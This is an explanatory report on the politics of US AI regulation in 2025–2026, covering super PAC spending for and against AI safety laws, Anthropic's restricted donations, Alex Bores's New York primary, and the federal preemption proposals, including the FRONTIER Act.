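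Meta concentrated on the states, where legislators were passing most of the AI laws. It planned to put $20 million into a super PAC for California and $45 million into another for state races elsewhere.

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican one, founded Public First to oppose Leading the Future. Their network consists of the social welfare organisation Public First Action and three super PACs. Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Leading the Future claimed to have raised $125 million in 2025, but its filings showed only $50 million when Transformer examined them in early 2026. The larger figure probably included pledges.

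Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action in February 2026. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had barred the group from using the gift to influence federal elections, though most newspapers had assumed it would pay for election advertising. Anthropic later gave another $20 million and said that neither gift could be used to help elect any candidate for federal, state or local office.

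The restriction limits election spending less than it appears to. A social welfare organisation can generally spend up to about half its money on election campaigns. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on educating the public, it can spend nearly as much of its other donors' money on elections. Anthropic's money also pays for work that those donors would otherwise have to fund.

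### Alex Bores's race in New York

Alex Bores, co-author of New York's RAISE Act, ran for an open House seat in Manhattan in 2026, and Leading the Future made him its main target. The group warned of a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules in one early advertisement. In others, it attacked him over his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities. Bores said he had left Palantir because of that work. He also pointed out that Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale had donated to Leading the Future.

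Bores had much more AI money behind him than against him, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*:

| Group | Main source of money | Side | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz, the Brockmans and others | Against Bores | More than $8 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | The Public First network | For Bores | More than $13 million |
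| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency executive | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC | AI workers and people linked to effective altruism and AI safety | For Bores | $2.5 million |

Employees of AI companies gave his campaign more than $450,000 directly. He still lost the Democratic primary in June, with about 35 per cent of the vote to Micah Lasher's 39.

The result is poor evidence that Leading the Future's money worked, because Lasher also had the backing of the retiring congressman and Governor Kathy Hochul, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent at least $10 million to help him. Bores's chances on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10 per cent when Leading the Future entered the race to 31 per cent on the day before the vote, and the attacks may have made him better known. It is just as hard to show that the safety groups' money helped Bores, since much of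 it arrived late. Lasher said he would not take instructions from either AI company.

### The November elections

Both networks had claimed victories in the spring primaries. Leading the Future backed winners in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois, while a Public First PAC spent more than $1.6 million helping Foushee fend off a challenger. Even with a safety group's support, Foushee's office evidently did not avoid the companies. Her legislative director later went on the industry's trip to Austin.

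Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that both networks largely withdrew their direct support for candidates in most general election races. The candidates Leading the Future still backed were mostly in seats considered safe. Dozens of its candidates won, but most of those in close races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Building the Future, a super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million on the South Carolina Republican Darline Graham, who lost her Senate seat. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown, whose defeat in 2024 had been Fairshake's greatest success, won election to the Senate again. In September, Brockman had already withdrawn a planned $25 million donation.

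Democrats took both chambers of Congress, so many of these Republicans would probably have lost whatever the super PACs did. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. But the question combined the two subjects, and some of those voters may have been angry about data centres' effect on electricity bills and had no opinion about safety frameworks.

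San Francisco voters elected Scott Wiener to the House, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This was the election result most directly tied to SB 1047 and SB 53.

### Conflicting rules and small firms

Companies that oppose state AI laws argue mainly that they can't run a national business under 50 sets of rules. At a conference in December 2026, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, gave the example of state laws that make online services check users' ages but restrict the personal information they may collect to do so. He also warned that states might define AI products differently, and that the costs would fall hardest on small companies, some of which might withdraw from a state altogether (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

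These complaints are strong when applied to state technology laws as a whole. Schruers's association counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. The complaints are much weaker against the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, which differ mainly in their reporting deadlines and in the Illinois audit. Those laws also have a revenue test, so a small firm that buys or adapts a model has nothing to file.

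The association also estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that its chief economist expects if companies adopt AI faster. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) pointed out that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers every kind of state AI law, so it doesn't isolate the cost of the frontier laws.

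Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, replied to Schruers that states had acted because Congress hadn't, and that their experiments gave Congress examples to build on. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center accepted the case for a common standard but wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections.

### Does safety advocacy serve Anthropic?

Opponents also suspect that the safety groups are helping one company against its rivals. Leading the Future criticised Bores for the support he received from competing PACs, and the technology critic Molly White said the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Anthropic (2026) denied that the policies it was funding were for its own benefit. It argued that they would increase scrutiny of companies like itself, and that transparency rules should spare developers of less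 powerful models.

The denial is only partly convincing. Anthropic told California legislators that it already did most of what SB 53 would require, so the law cost it less than it would cost a competitor starting from nothing. Anthropic also wants the government to stop "distillation attacks", in which a rival trains a model on the outputs of a better one. Stopping them may help national security, but it would also protect Anthropic's main product.

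The history of the bills is harder to reconcile with the charge that these groups were working for Anthropic, because they repeatedly asked for more than it wanted. In 2023, the Center for AI Policy wanted permits for dangerous systems, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing. The sponsors of SB 1047 had their bill in the legislature two years before Anthropic's first gift to Public First Action, and Anthropic would not support the bill until Wiener had softened it. Anthropic has since moved closer to the groups' position. When it announced its second gift, it said that transparency alone was no longer enough and that governments should eventually be able to block dangerous models.

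The concern about money is stronger for Public First Action. Anthropic had made only its first gift to the group by the end of June 2026, and the second could have raised Anthropic's share of the group's funding to as much as 40 per cent. A group that depends so heavily on one developer might hesitate to criticise it, just as sceptics of catastrophic risk were reportedly reluctant to criticise Open Philanthropy. But Public First Action did not sponsor SB 1047 or SB 53, so its funding does little to explain why Encode and the other sponsors wanted those bills.

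### Federal preemption

The industry's larger aim is preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Its first major attempt failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

President Trump then tried to achieve part of this without Congress. In December 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit or lost funding can influence legislators. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on suits by the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends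 No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 offered federal rules in return for preempting state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A safety group complained in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Leading the Future had supported Obernolte in his primary that month and praised him as a legislative champion.

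In July, the two members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would cover developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. It would require independent audits and incident reports, and let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. No state's frontier law gives an official that power. In exchange, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, independent audits or incident reporting.

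Those three subjects make up most of the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. The word "new" suggests that existing laws would survive but that legislators could not strengthen them. California, for example, could not restore the audits it dropped from SB 53. It is less clear whether Illinois's audit rule would count as new, because the governor has signed it but companies do not have to comply until 2028. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, regulate the businesses that use AI and set conditions for their own purchases.

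After the November elections, Trahan proposed replacing this clause with "floor preemption", which would let states keep or pass laws more protective than the federal one and override only weaker laws. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline would survive if the federal deadline were longer. But SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report most incidents and 24 hours for those that put lives in immediate danger, so it could be weaker than a federal rule in one respect and stronger in another. Someone would have to decide whether to compare whole laws or individual clauses. A company that wants one national standard would also gain little from a floor, since states could still pass stricter laws.

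Obernolte had not agreed to the change by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, four short of the 60 they would usually need to end debate, and Trump could veto anything they pass. Schruers expected some federal action on AI, but neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive law within a year.
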